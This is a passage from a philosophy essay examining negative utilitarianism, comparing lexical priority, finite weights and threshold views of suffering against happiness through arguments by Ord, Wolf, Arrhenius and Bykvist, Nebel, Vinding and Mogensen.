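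Under the lexical rule, the patient comes first every time. After a thousand million choices, he has gained one unit of relief, about as much as the woman in the garden gains from avoiding the thorn. If his pain started at 500 units, 499 would remain. The other residents, meanwhile, have gone without a million units of happiness.

All three readings of priority favour the patient. On one, the outcome in which he suffers even slightly less is better, however many parks the city gives up. On the lexical ranking of duties, the city has a duty to build parks, but its duty to the patient always overrides it. On the split, building parks would be generous, but it is wrong as long as the money could help the patient.

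Rawls's condition on lexical orders is that people must be able to fulfil the earlier principles before the later ones come into play. A society can meet this condition by establishing equal liberties and then turning to economic questions. The city fails it because it can't finish reducing the patient's suffering. Its duty is "satiable" in Wolf's sense, since it would end if no ill-being were left, but this doesn't help if the ill-being can't be eliminated. Happiness would then matter only in choices that make no difference to the patient, such as what colour to paint his hospital.

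An actual city would not reach this point quickly. It would have other sick people to help first, since a million would do far more for most of them than for this patient. Schools and parks also prevent a good deal of boredom, loneliness and ill health. Nobody who gives priority to reducing suffering would cut the residents' budget so far that they suffered more than the patient gained. But within this limit the city could still take everything except what keeps the residents from suffering, and by spending a million at a time it would eventually leave them with only muzak and potatoes.

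We could try to fix the theory by giving the city a duty it can complete, such as providing every treatment that relieves at least one unit of suffering per million spent. It could then build parks with the rest of its money. This meets Rawls's condition, but we need a reason to stop at one unit. The natural reason is that a less effective treatment does too little good compared with what the money could do for everyone else, and lexical priority forbids that comparison.

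Fairness could provide a different reason. Perhaps every resident has a claim to some share of the common budget, and the patient can't claim all of it. Wolf's theory is impure, so it could include such a claim without weighing happiness against suffering. But fair shares might also prevent the city from buying a new treatment that would completely cure the patient for ten times his share, which Wolf would want it to buy. If the other residents' claims can block the trace of relief, we need to know why they can't block the cure. Perhaps only the cure matters enough to override them, but then the amount of relief determines whether people may keep money they would spend on enjoying themselves.

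The patient might also tell the city to stop spending money on him. If the duty is owed to him, he can presumably release the city from it. But if he says nothing, or asks the city to go on, it must still put his relief before the other residents' happiness. A lexical threshold view would not obviously help them either, because his pain is severe even though the relief is slight.

### A trade everyone wants

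Ord thinks the main argument against negative utilitarianism is a different one, which he calls the worse-for-everyone argument. Suppose everyone in a population wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. A unit measures how much an experience adds to or subtracts from a person's well-being, so each person gains 5 units overall. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians must still oppose the trade. So must someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, since 10 − (10 × 5) is −40. Ord concludes that they would oppose something good for everyone.

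He thinks we often make trades like this, for instance when we go to the gym, run for a bus to get to the theatre, or stay hungry to see the end of a film. Knutsson doubts that these are trades of suffering for happiness. A healthy person may not suffer at the gym, and if she does, exercise probably prevents worse suffering later. Someone who leaves a film early may be frustrated at not knowing how it ends. Knutsson proposes a clearer example, in which a person lets a medical company make her ill briefly and spends the payment on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it is quite reasonable to call this trade imprudent.

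It is, but champagne is not much better than decent sparkling wine. If a day of mild illness gave us an extra year of great joy, most of us would think it imprudent to refuse. Knutsson's point about everyday life shows that we can rarely observe a pure trade of suffering for happiness, but it doesn't settle how we should judge one in a thought experiment.

Negative utilitarians can also say that people should make these decisions for themselves. Knutsson and Vinding think that interfering would usually do more harm than good in practice. Wolf already holds that people have a right to make their own decisions about having children, so he could go further and recognize a similar right to accept suffering for the sake of happiness. That right might override any duty to prevent the trade.

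Consent doesn't solve the whole problem. It gives other people a reason not to interfere, but on the lexical ranking of outcomes the trade still makes the world worse. It also leaves out anyone who cannot consent. Suppose a couple could take their small child to the seaside. She would be carsick for an hour and then have a glorious week, but she would be perfectly content at home. If only consent can justify her hour of suffering, they should stay at home. Parents have a right to decide such things, but presumably they should use it for the child's good, so we still need to know whether the trip is good for her.

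Consent does not help much in the rose garden either. The woman in Ord's version would presumably agree to the prick, since she thinks the rose is worth it. But if she refused, we would have to take away everyone's joy, including hers.

A simpler view is that a person's happiness can make up for her own suffering. The child would then gain from the trip, as would the whole population from Ord's trade, and the woman's joy would make up for her pinprick whether or not she consented to it. Ryder and Harnad accept this kind of compensation and reject it only between different people.

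But we can change the rose garden again so that the prick falls on a shepherd who lives on muzak and potatoes whatever we do. He gets none of the joy, so it can't compensate him. If one person's happiness can never outweigh another's pain, everyone else must still give up their joy to spare him the prick. Arrhenius and Bykvist reject a rule this strict. They think one person's insect bite would surely not make a world bad on the whole if everyone else lived in paradise.

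Arrhenius and Bykvist also doubt that happiness can always make up for suffering within the same life. In one example, a medicine makes every moment of adult life very slightly happier, but children have to take it daily, which makes their childhood wretched. They would have had good adult lives without it. If they live long enough, their small gains add up to more than the suffering. Arrhenius and Bykvist still think it would be wrong to give them the medicine, even though the same person suffers and benefits.

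Vinding goes further by treating each moment of suffering as a victim. The moment when the thorn goes in contains no joy, and he thinks it is far from trivial to claim that pleasure at some other moment outweighs the pain. On this view, Ord's trade isn't good for everyone, because the moments of suffering only lose by it. But the view also gives the woman's judgement about her own life no special authority. If she says that the rose was worth the thorn, Vinding can reply that the moment of enjoying the rose isn't the moment of feeling the thorn. This fits the childhood case rather well, but with a pricked thumb it seems to exaggerate the distance between one minute and the next.

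Vinding also gives the reverse case, in which everyone would rather not endure some intense suffering for a pleasure that a classical utilitarian considers twice as great. The classical utilitarian would favour the trade against everyone's wishes. This is a good objection to someone who compares only the intensity of feelings, but Ord's units already measure what is good or bad for people. If people are right to refuse the trade, Ord can say that the suffering was more than 5 units bad for them.

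According to Knutsson, negative utilitarians can escape Ord's argument in two ways. They can hold that suffering is worse *for the individual* than happiness is good for her, so that morality and self-interest give suffering the same extra importance. Or they can deny that anything is good or bad for individuals, and say that there are only facts about people's minds, and judgements about what we should do. Then the trade can't be good for everyone.

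Neither reply suits Wolf very well. He writes that happiness is clearly good for those who enjoy it and misery bad for those who suffer it, so he can't deny that things are good or bad for individuals. To defend a strict lexical view with the other reply, he would have to say that no amount of joy could make up for the slightest pain, even from the person's own point of view. Everyone who wants Ord's trade would then be mistaken about their own interests. Ord calls this "a crazy view about what is good for someone". Vinding objects that Epicureans and many Buddhists hold views of this kind, but such views fit poorly with Wolf's belief that ordinary people can have good lives, since ordinary lives contain pain.

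### Ten to one

Someone who dislikes these results could still hold that suffering matters more than happiness but give it only a finite extra weight. In one version, which Arrhenius and Bykvist take from Griffin, it takes a fairly large amount of happiness to outweigh a fairly small amount of suffering. They find a similar thought in W. D. Ross, who held that we may inflict pain on one person to give another pleasure only if the pleasure is substantially greater. With a weight of 10, the results in the three cases are as follows.

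| Case | Suffering avoided, times 10 | Happiness given up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn prick | 10 | 999,000 | Keep the joy. |
| Patient, for each million | 0.01 | 1,000 | Build the park. |
| Ord's trade, per person | 50 | 10 | Refuse the trade. |

The first two verdicts are much more plausible than the lexical ones. The weight also determines when the city should stop treating the patient. If an early treatment relieved 200 units of pain for a million, it would count for 2,000 and take priority over the park. The city would keep paying for treatment until the next million would relieve less than 100 units.

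In the rose garden, it matters whether we apply the weight to outcomes or to duties. Suppose we keep the split but allow happiness to excuse leaving someone in pain when the happiness is at least ten times as great as the pain. You may then let the woman prick her thumb. But if happiness never creates a duty, you may also prevent the prick and let everyone's joy disappear. To say that you *must* save the joy, we have to give up the other half of Wolf's theory and accept some obligation to promote happiness. The Weak Negative Doctrine that Griffin describes includes such an obligation, though it is weaker than the obligation to eliminate suffering.

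The main problem with a finite weight is that enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. In Wolf's original choice, a large enough population of blissful people would justify leaving six billion in misery. Arrhenius and Bykvist give a more ordinary example. Radiation from uranium mines gives people living nearby cancer and ruins their lives, while electricity from nuclear power makes everyone else slightly better off. Suppose 100 people each suffer 1,000 units, and their combined suffering counts as a million units after weighting. If each consumer gains a hundredth of a unit, any more than 100 million consumers are enough to justify the mine, and a higher weight only raises that number.

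For this reason Arrhenius and Bykvist, who call themselves negative utilitarians, reject a constant weight. Instead, they put a ceiling on the value of happiness but none on the badness of suffering. A happy moment is worth more the more intense it is, but its value never reaches a certain limit. To find the value of the happiness in a life, they arrange its happy moments from best to worst and count the best one in full. They multiply the value of the next by a number below 1, the one after that by the square of this number, and so on. They combine the values of good lives in the same way. If the limit for a moment is 10 and the number is 0.9 at both stages, the happiness in a life can never be worth more than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and all the good lives together can never be worth more than 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

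These figures give the right answers about the thorn and the mine. The loss of a world's joy can easily outweigh one unit of pain, but no number of consumers can outweigh the 100,000 units of suffering near the mine.

Unfortunately, the theory can still give the patient priority over nearly everyone else. Suppose his life is bad overall, and the city's 200 happiest residents have lives worth 80 each. A million spent on the school would raise everyone else's life from 50 to 60. Because these lives come after the first 200, the theory multiplies their gains by 0.9 at least 200 times. However many people benefit, the total improvement is less than a ten-millionth of a unit, so a thousandth of a unit of relief for the patient takes precedence. With a multiplier closer to 1, the same result would require more very happy residents. Arrhenius and Bykvist acknowledge that their theory has an anti-egalitarian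 consequence. In this example, it also brings back much of the problem with lexical priority, since the school that nearly everyone needs counts for almost nothing.

### Ten times what?

Ord doubts that a finite extra weight makes sense. To say that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, we need a way to identify equal amounts of each, and he can think of only two. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness by definition, so it can't have extra weight. If we measure them by their effect on a person's well-being, the weight makes sense, but the view is then open to the worse-for-everyone argument.

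Vinding suggests a third measure, which is how intense the experiences feel. Arrhenius and Bykvist had already worked out a similar theory. They treat pleasure and displeasure as empirical facts, like length or weight, and consider their moral value separately. A pleasant experience is like an object with positive weight, and an unpleasant one is like an object that makes any load lighter. If experiences behave as this analogy requires, we can say that one is twice as pleasant as another is unpleasant, and then ask how much each matters. They admit that this is "a big 'if'".

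Mayerfeld thinks we can often tell intuitively that a particular pain and a particular pleasure are about equally great. Knutsson mentions another method, counting just noticeable differences. Suppose a headache is thirty just noticeable steps below a neutral experience and a hot bath is thirty steps above it. The two are then equal in magnitude, and with a weight of 10 it would take ten such baths, each as long as the headache, to make up for it. This gives the weight a definite meaning, but it is less clear that a noticeable step towards agony is the same amount of anything as a noticeable step towards bliss. Knutsson himself tends to agree with Ord that a single scale is hard to make sense of.

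Knutsson and Vinding both reply that classical utilitarians have the same problem, because if it is unclear what it means for suffering to matter ten times as much as happiness, it should be just as unclear what it means for the two to matter equally. This is partly right, since classical utilitarians do need a common scale. But they can use well-being, the measure Ord prefers, without having to oppose trades that are good for everyone.

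A supporter of extra weight can do the same if she includes the weight in her account of well-being. Suppose a pain is ten times as bad for someone as an equally intense pleasure is good. The 5 units of ill-being in Ord's trade are then half a unit of felt pain, while the 10 units of well-being are 10 units of felt pleasure. Weighting the felt pain by 10 gives 10 − (10 × 0.5) = 5, so she approves of the trade, as Ord thinks she should. She goes wrong only if she also multiplies the 5 units of ill-being by ten, because they already include the weight.

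Rachels, who objected to Wolf's much stronger claim, seems to hold a view of this kind. Knutsson quotes a later paper in which Rachels says that suffering is worse than ecstasy is good, because a person is better off with a neutral experience than with suffering and ecstasy for equal lengths of time. A classical utilitarian could agree with this and still add up well-being in the usual way, so any disagreement with Rachels would be about how bad pain is.

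## From agony to a pinprick in small steps

If suffering has only a finite extra weight, enough happiness can outweigh any agony. If it has full lexical priority, preventing a pricked thumb comes before making a whole world happy. The lexical threshold view, on which happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not agony, seems to avoid both results. Its defenders don't have to give priority to sparing the woman in the rose garden a thorn prick. They can still say that we should help Wolf's six billion people before creating blissful ones, provided that the six billion are suffering badly enough.

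The threshold must lie somewhere between a pinprick and agony. The main objection to the view is that there is no plausible place to put it.

### A thousand people for one

Suppose pain comes in 101 levels, from a pinprick at level 1 to extreme agony at level 101, and people can barely tell neighbouring levels apart. One person is at level 101, and we can end her pain only if 1,000 other people suffer at level 100 for just as long. This seems a bad trade, because their pain is almost as severe as hers and far more people suffer it. We could then end the pain of each of those 1,000 people by having another 1,000 suffer at level 99, and so on.

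| Trades made | People suffering | Level of pain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 (agony) |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 51 |
| 100 | 10³⁰⁰ | 1 (pinprick) |

If every trade makes things worse, the last outcome is worse than the first, so 10³⁰⁰ pinpricks are worse than one person's agony. On the threshold view, some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick. Suppose one happy year is enough. Then 10³⁰⁰ happy years should outweigh 10³⁰⁰ pinpricks. Since the agony is less bad than the pinpricks, the same happy years should outweigh the agony too, in which case there is no threshold.

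The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, makes the argument with an example about hot water. Being boiled at 200 degrees is torture, but it is surely worse for 100 people to be boiled at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people at 199.98. After enough of these steps, an enormous number of people sit in water that is only mildly uncomfortable.

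One reader replied that agony differs from discomfort in kind, because a speck of dust and an injury activate different nerve fibres, and a trillion weak signals never add up to one signal of agony. That may be true within one brain, but the argument adds up pain across people, and nobody thinks that a trillion uncomfortable people jointly feel agony. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, makes the better point that defenders should define a threshold by how an experience feels rather than by a stimulus such as temperature, because a tiny rise in temperature might make pain much worse. The 101 levels already allow for this, because they are levels of felt pain.

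A defender could still reject one of the trades, say the one from level 60 to level 59. Bentham's Bulldog makes this harder by dividing that trade into smaller steps. Suppose one person suffers at level 60 for ten minutes. We replace this with 100,000 people suffering at the same level for one second less, then make the same replacement for each of them, and so on. After 599 rounds, 10²⁹⁹⁵ people suffer at level 60 for one second each. Finally, we let each of them suffer at level 59 for ten minutes instead. Anyone who rejects the original trade must also reject one of these steps. They must hold either that shortening the pain by one second can matter more than multiplying the number of victims by 100,000, or that ten minutes of pain can be no worse than one second of pain that feels almost the same.

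### Ord's three possible breaks

Ord states the argument in terms of how many times as bad one thing is as another. He goes down the levels from a million people in agony to a million pinpricks, reduces the pinpricks to one, and then compares that one with happiness. The argument has five premises.

1. A finite series of barely detectable steps leads from agony to a pinprick.
2. The suffering of a million people at any level is only finitely many times as bad as that of a million people at the next level down.
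3. Adding one more pinprick to any number of pinpricks never makes things infinitely worse.
4. Some amount of happiness, such as a happy year without suffering, outweighs one pinprick.
5. However much happiness there is, adding enough more can always improve the world by a further small, fixed amount.

The first three assumptions imply that a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. The last two imply that some amount of happiness can outweigh the pinprick and that happiness can grow to any multiple of that value, so enough happiness outweighs the agony. Ord also assumes that agony, pinpricks and happiness all fall on one scale, where it makes sense to multiply.

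Defenders of the threshold view accept premise 4, which separates them from people who give suffering full lexical priority. Premise 1 is hard to deny. Ord concludes that these defenders must accept a sharp break in the intensity of suffering, the number of pinpricks or the value of added happiness.

Knutsson objects to the word "infinitely", since a defender can say that some suffering is worse than any number of lesser pains without calling it infinitely worse. Vinding's critique for the Center for Reducing Suffering adds that Ord assumes values behave like real numbers and add up in the ordinary way, which already rules out a lexical view. These are fair criticisms of Ord's version, but the hundred trades don't depend on any such scale. They require only that each outcome is worse than the one before and that "worse than" is transitive: if one outcome is worse than a second, and the second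 is worse than a third, the first is worse than the third.

### From a weak break to a strong one

A break between two levels of suffering can be strong or weak. In a strong break, one person suffering at the higher level is worse than any number of people suffering at the next level down. In a weak break, it may take more than one person suffering at the higher level to be worse than any number at the next level down.

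Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved a theorem about such series, quoted in Nebel's *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015). Applied to pain, it concerns any finite series of levels in which some number of people suffering at the top level is worse than any number at the bottom. If we can compare every pair of outcomes and the comparisons are transitive, there must be at least a weak break between two neighbouring levels.

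If there were no weak break, then for any number of people at one level, some number at the next level down would be at least as bad. By going down one level at a time, we could match any number of people in agony with a number of pinpricks that is at least as bad. A defender who thinks that happiness can outweigh any number of pinpricks but not agony has to deny this.

A weak break may seem tolerable because at least it doesn't require us to put a single person before everyone who suffers almost as much. For example, three people suffering at level 60 would be worse than any number suffering at level 59, but one person at level 60 would be no worse than a million at level 59.

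Karsten Klint Jensen proved that this compromise is unstable if we accept separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. Nebel explains the proof using good lives, but it works the same way for pain.

- One person at level 60 is no worse than a million people at level 59.
- If we add a second person at level 60 to both sides, two people at level 60 are no worse than one person at level 60 and a million at level 59.
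- We can now replace that one person with another million at level 59. So two people at level 60 are no worse than two million at level 59.
- By the same reasoning, three people at level 60 are no worse than three million at level 59.

This contradicts the assumption that three people suffering at level 60 is worse than any number suffering at level 59. A weak break therefore becomes a strong one, and the defender must prefer a trillion people suffering at level 59 to one person suffering at level 60.

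Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses the difference between the two kinds of break to defend thresholds. Suppose a series runs from a stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torture, and that three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Enough stubbed toes are then worse than one second of torture, enough one-second tortures are worse than a two-second torture, and enough two-second tortures are worse than a three-second one. There is no strong break between neighbours, even though no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds of torture.

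By Jensen's reasoning, this is possible only if the seconds don't simply add up. That is quite plausible within one person's experience. Three continuous seconds of torture may be much worse than three separate ones, and Vinding gives the similar example of three torture methods that become unbearable only when used together. But we can treat the whole unbearable experience as level 101 and make it slightly milder, one step at a time. This new series must still contain a weak break, and separability between people makes that break strong.

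To prevent this, a defender would also have to reject separability between people. Vinding mentions a view on which the total badness of mildly bad lives levels off below a certain limit as their number grows. Bentham's Bulldog objects to a similar proposal about dust specks, asking why the badness of a speck in one person's eye should depend on specks in the eyes of people in distant galaxies.

### Four other ways out

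A defender could instead cap the value of happiness, as Arrhenius and Bykvist do. This rejects Ord's fifth premise and so avoids his conclusion. It requires no sudden jump, because the value of added happiness shrinks gradually.

The drawback is that the ceiling limits how much suffering happiness can outweigh, whatever the suffering consists of, whereas many people drawn to a threshold wanted to single out agony. Suppose the ceiling is a million units, as in an illustration by Knutsson. If a pinprick counts as one unit and pinpricks add up, happiness can't outweigh two million pinpricks. It can still outweigh one person's agony, unless that agony alone counts as more than a million units.

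Nebel gives up completeness, the assumption that of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. In his theory, a life's well-being has an important dimension and a trivial one. We can adapt this to suffering by counting units of agony and mild pain separately, with limits of, say, 10 and 1,000. Suppose the first of two outcomes contains less agony and the second less mild pain.

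| Less agony in the first outcome | More mild pain in the first outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 400 units | The first is better. |
| 5 units | 600 units, or any larger amount | Neither is better. |
| 11 units | Any amount | The first is better. |

If two outcomes differ by more than 10 units of agony, the one with less agony is better, however much mild pain it contains. A smaller difference in agony can still outweigh up to 100 times as much mild pain. If the difference in mild pain is greater than that, the outcomes are "on a par", which means that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. This theory satisfies separability but avoids strong breaks.

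Nebel's solution doesn't remove every break. He shows that if we keep transitivity and separability, a weak break still implies that no number of people at the lower level is worse than one person at the higher level, though the one person needn't be worse than they are. He finds this much easier to accept. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, presents a starker choice for lexical views about good lives. Either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or our ability to rank populations is "radically incomplete". Nebel's solution also weakens the priority of agony. If neither outcome is better, the ranking gives us no reason to help the person in agony first, and in the table it may not give us one until we reach 11 units.

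Stuart Rachels rejects transitivity. In his 1998 dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, he compares 26 lives labelled A to Z. Life A is a year of agony, and each later life lasts 100 times as long as the one before but contains slightly milder pain. Life Z therefore lasts 10⁵⁰ years, and its pain at every moment is only a little worse than being temporarily unconscious. Rachels thinks each life is worse than the one before, but Z isn't worse than A.

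Rachels considers an argument that he is wrong about Z. If a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and a long pain is exactly as bad as its three-second parts together, then a long enough period of mild pain must be worse than a year of agony. Rachels accepts a version of the claim about parts but rejects the first premise. He can't tell by intuition whether a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, but people who have known severe suffering overwhelmingly prefer Z to A. He concedes that this evidence is weaker because we struggle to imagine 10⁵⁰ years, and relies more on another example, a series of nine headaches lasting from five minutes to a day.

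Larry Temkin also rejects transitivity, but most philosophers keep it. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if something gets better and then gets better again, it should end up better than it began. Rejecting transitivity also causes a problem when we compare combinations of things. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The pair A and B seems better than the pair B and C, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But both pairs contain B, and C is better than A, so the second pair also seems better than the first.

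The sharp line remains even if we give up transitivity. Without using transitivity, we can compare each level directly with agony by asking whether some number of people suffering at that level would be worse than one person in agony. At level 100 the answer is yes, and at level 1, according to the defender, it is no. As we go down, there must then be a last level at which the answer is yes. Bentham's Bulldog credits Theron Pummer with this point.

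The remaining possibility is that the threshold is vague. Knutsson compares it to baldness. Some people are bald and others are not, but we needn't believe that a single hair makes the difference. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the last "yes" comes at level 60 or level 59. This explains well why nobody can name the level, but it is less clear that it makes the break acceptable. Little depends on whether a borderline case counts as bald, whereas here a barely noticeable difference would help decide whether the suffering of 10³⁰⁰ people can count for more than that of one. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that anything so important could be vague. Nebel replies to this kind of worry that we already give great weight to vague distinctions, such as the one between a life worth living and one that isn't. But a life near that borderline has little value or disvalue either way, so a small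 change there needn't make a great difference.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality* argues that a break can be abrupt even when the difference is small. For example, a slightly bad experience is only slightly worse than a neutral one, yet it is worse than any number of neutral ones. This is true because neutral experiences contain no badness to add up. But pain at level 59 is already terrible, and a second person suffering it makes things worse.

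A defender could also make the approach to the threshold gradual. For example, the happiness needed to outweigh a pain at level s could be s/(60 − s) happy years. At level 30 one happy year is enough, at level 59 it takes 59, at level 59.999 it takes nearly 60,000, and at level 60 no amount is enough. There is then no sudden jump from pains that a little happiness outweighs to pains that no amount can. But people can't feel the difference between 59.999 and 60, so the curve still implies that happiness can outweigh one of two pains that feel the same but not the other.

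The least abrupt threshold view probably combines vagueness with Nebel's incomparability. Its defenders don't have to prioritize one person at level 60 over a trillion at level 59, but they also can't claim that one person's agony always comes first.

### Torture, dust and the child in Omelas

These drawbacks might be worth accepting if it were obvious that no number of pinpricks could be worse than agony. Ord and Bentham's Bulldog both distrust this judgement because people are bad at imagining large numbers. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

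The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* compares extreme suffering with ugly art. Someone who thinks ugly art is bad in itself can still think that no amount of it is as bad as extreme suffering, and this needn't be because she can't imagine enough paintings. That seems right, so a lexical judgement needn't be a mistake about numbers. But the comparison doesn't help to find a break between two kinds of pain that feel almost the same, because paintings and agony are very different, whereas small steps connect agony with a pinprick.

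Jamie Mayerfeld finds support for a threshold in a thought experiment by William James, which inspired Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". The boundless contentment of the city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child, who sits starving in her own filth beneath one of its buildings. If anyone relieved her suffering, the city's happiness would end at once. Most citizens learn to live with this. A few leave and never come back, and many readers sympathize with them.

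Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that these readers are judging the value of outcomes. He thinks they sympathize because the city wrongs the child. The people who leave don't help her, but they stop taking part in the wrong. A prohibition on using an innocent person for other people's benefit explains this better than the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh her misery.

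To test his explanation, Mogensen changes the story. The child now lives in a distant country, and the happiness of Omelas doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He is no longer sure that the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. Mayerfeld says his own judgement about James's case stays the same when nobody uses the suffering as a means. The revised story is a much better test of a duty to relieve misery, because nobody in it wrongs the child except perhaps by failing to help. Since the two philosophers disagree about the revised story, the original gives much less support to a threshold than it first seems to.

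### Mogensen's proof

Mogensen gives a better argument for a threshold, based on general principles about populations, though he doesn't claim we should accept its conclusion. The argument is about whole lives rather than single pains. X, Y and Z are populations, X + Y is the two combined, "≽" means "is at least as good as", and "≻" means "is better than". [tortured] is one person with an extremely bad life, [lousy] is one person whose life is almost but not quite worth living, and m[tortured] is m people with tortured lives.

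| Premise | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (C) | Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity (T) | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Separability (S) | Adding the same people to both sides doesn't change the ranking. | X ≽ Y if and only if X + Z ≽ Y + Z |
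| CON-RRC | Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones. | For some m and every n, n[lousy] ≻ m[tortured] |
| Always outweighable (AO) | If we add good lives together with enough bad ones, however mildly bad, we make things worse. | For any X, any Y made up of good lives and any bad level, there is an n such that X ≻ X + Y + n[bad] |

The fourth premise gets its name from the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion (RRC), which it contradicts. According to the RRC, ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony would be less bad than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living.

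The proof first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones.

1. Suppose it isn't. Then by C, [tortured] ≽ k[lousy] for some number k.
2. Adding a tortured life to both sides gives 2[tortured] ≽ k[lousy] + [tortured]. Adding k lousy lives to both sides of step 1 gives k[lousy] + [tortured] ≽ 2k[lousy]. So by T, 2[tortured] ≽ 2k[lousy].
3. Repeating this gives m[tortured] ≽ mk[lousy], which contradicts CON-RRC. So n[lousy] ≻ [tortured] for every n.

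This is Jensen's method again. The second half brings in the good lives.

4. By AO, there is an n such that X ≻ X + Y + n[lousy].
5. By step 3 and S, X + Y + n[lousy] ≻ X + Y + [tortured].
6. By T, X ≻ X + Y + [tortured].

However many good lives Y contains, and however good they are, it would be better not to add them if one tortured life came with them. Suppose Y is 20 billion blissful people. By AO, there is some number of lousy lives, perhaps a trillion, such that adding them along with the blissful people would make things worse. One tortured life is worse than a trillion lousy ones, so adding it along with the blissful people would make things even worse.

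### What it costs to reject a premise

Mogensen finds C the easiest of the first three premises to give up, but giving it up achieves little. C is needed only in the first half of the proof. Without it, we can skip to the second half and use m tortured lives instead of one, which gives X ≻ X + Y + m[tortured]. If m is ten billion, then ten billion tortured lives outweigh any number of good ones. Ten billion is small compared with the expected number of future people, which an estimate Mogensen cites puts at 10²⁸. Without C, we can also still show that adding a single tortured life, together with any number of good lives, never makes the world at least as good as it was before.

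Mogensen can't take rejecting T seriously. Giving up S would mean that the value of adding people could depend on people we can't affect, such as the ancient Egyptians. Parfit found it absurd that research in Egyptology could be relevant to whether we should have children.

If we reject CON-RRC, the simplest alternative is to accept the RRC. Classical utilitarians already do, because they think that for any number of tortured lives, enough slightly bad lives would contain more misery in total. We could also deny that either population is worse than the other, but if adding a bad life always makes things worse, we must then give up completeness. If we keep the other premises, it also follows that the end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, even if everyone else in that future were blissfully happy.

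The sequence argument targets the same premise. If we can get from a tortured life to a lousy one by small steps, and each step down makes things worse when enough people take it, the RRC follows. So we can't use Mogensen's proof to answer Ord, because someone who accepts the hundred trades will reject CON-RRC and won't get to the second half of the proof. But the proof does make Ord's argument harder to resist. Anyone who denies that enough slightly bad lives could be worse than ten billion tortured ones already accepts a lexical break between bad lives, and if she also accepts the other premises, she must accept a threshold for happiness as well.

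The remaining option is to reject AO and say that some lives are so good that adding them could justify adding any number of lousy ones. Mogensen shows how this could work by giving each life two numbers, the first for what is deep and important and the second for what is trivial. We add up each number separately across a population, and the second total matters only when the first totals are equal. An excellent life might be (1, 0), a lousy one (0, −1) and a tortured one (−5, 0). One excellent life and a million lousy ones add up to (1, −1,000,000), which is better than adding no lives. A tortured life is still worse than any number of lousy ones, so CON-RRC holds. But six excellent lives outweigh a tortured one, so enough happiness can outweigh any suffering.

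Whether AO is true may matter a great deal in practice. Mogensen suggests that the lives of very many animals may be only slightly bad, for example those of the young in species that produce enormous numbers of offspring, most of which soon die. If AO is true, these lives could together outweigh all the happiness in the world, but if it is false, the best human lives might outweigh any number of them.

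Wolf would have no reason to reject AO, because on his ranking one slightly bad life already outweighs any number of good ones. Mogensen's argument is more useful to someone who starts with weaker convictions, but it supports only a threshold for whole lives. It doesn't follow that no amount of happiness can outweigh an hour of agony in a good life. Mogensen also points out that his conclusion is only about which populations are better and doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do.

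### A threshold for duties

Conversely, someone could accept all hundred trades and rank the value of outcomes without any threshold, yet still think people have a duty to relieve agony before they promote anyone's happiness.

Ordinary morality contains many duties with limits of this kind. In one of Nebel's examples, it may be wrong to take an innocent person's organs to save two lives, but obligatory to do so to save a million. The permissibility of a sexual act can depend on whether consent was informed and free, though both conditions have borderline cases. Few people conclude from such cases that the limits don't exist.

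A precise limit is easier to defend in a rule than in a basic duty. A hospital might treat everyone whose pain scores at least 7 out of 10 before it spends anything on its garden. The staff need a line they can apply, and a slightly different one would do almost as well, so they don't have to believe that a pain of 7 is vastly worse than one of 6.9. But a classical utilitarian could adopt the same rule as a practical priority, and she would want to break it if enough happiness were at stake.

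A basic duty with a threshold must hold even then. Suppose you can do only one of three things: end one person's agony, prevent 10³⁰⁰ pinpricks, or create an enormous amount of happiness. If you accept the hundred trades, you should prevent the pinpricks rather than end the agony. Pinpricks are below the threshold, so you may create the happiness rather than prevent them. But the duty requires you to end the agony rather than create the happiness.

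This would be circular as a ranking of outcomes, but it is less strange as a set of duties. When all three options are open, you may not create the happiness, because you could end the agony instead. Of the other two, you must prevent the pinpricks. If ending the agony becomes impossible, you may create the happiness, even though you weren't going to end the agony anyway. What we may do often depends on what else we could do. We saw this earlier in Horton's case, where it is wrong to give up your arms to save one child only because the same sacrifice would save two. Rachels relies on a related idea when he says that a rational person won't always choose what is better, and that we may have a special reason to avoid an option with much greater pain than another.

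A defender could avoid the circle by holding that no amount of happiness can justify leaving more than a certain total of suffering unrelieved. You must then also prevent the 10³⁰⁰ pinpricks rather than create the happiness. But such a duty, like a ceiling on the value of happiness, doesn't single out agony.

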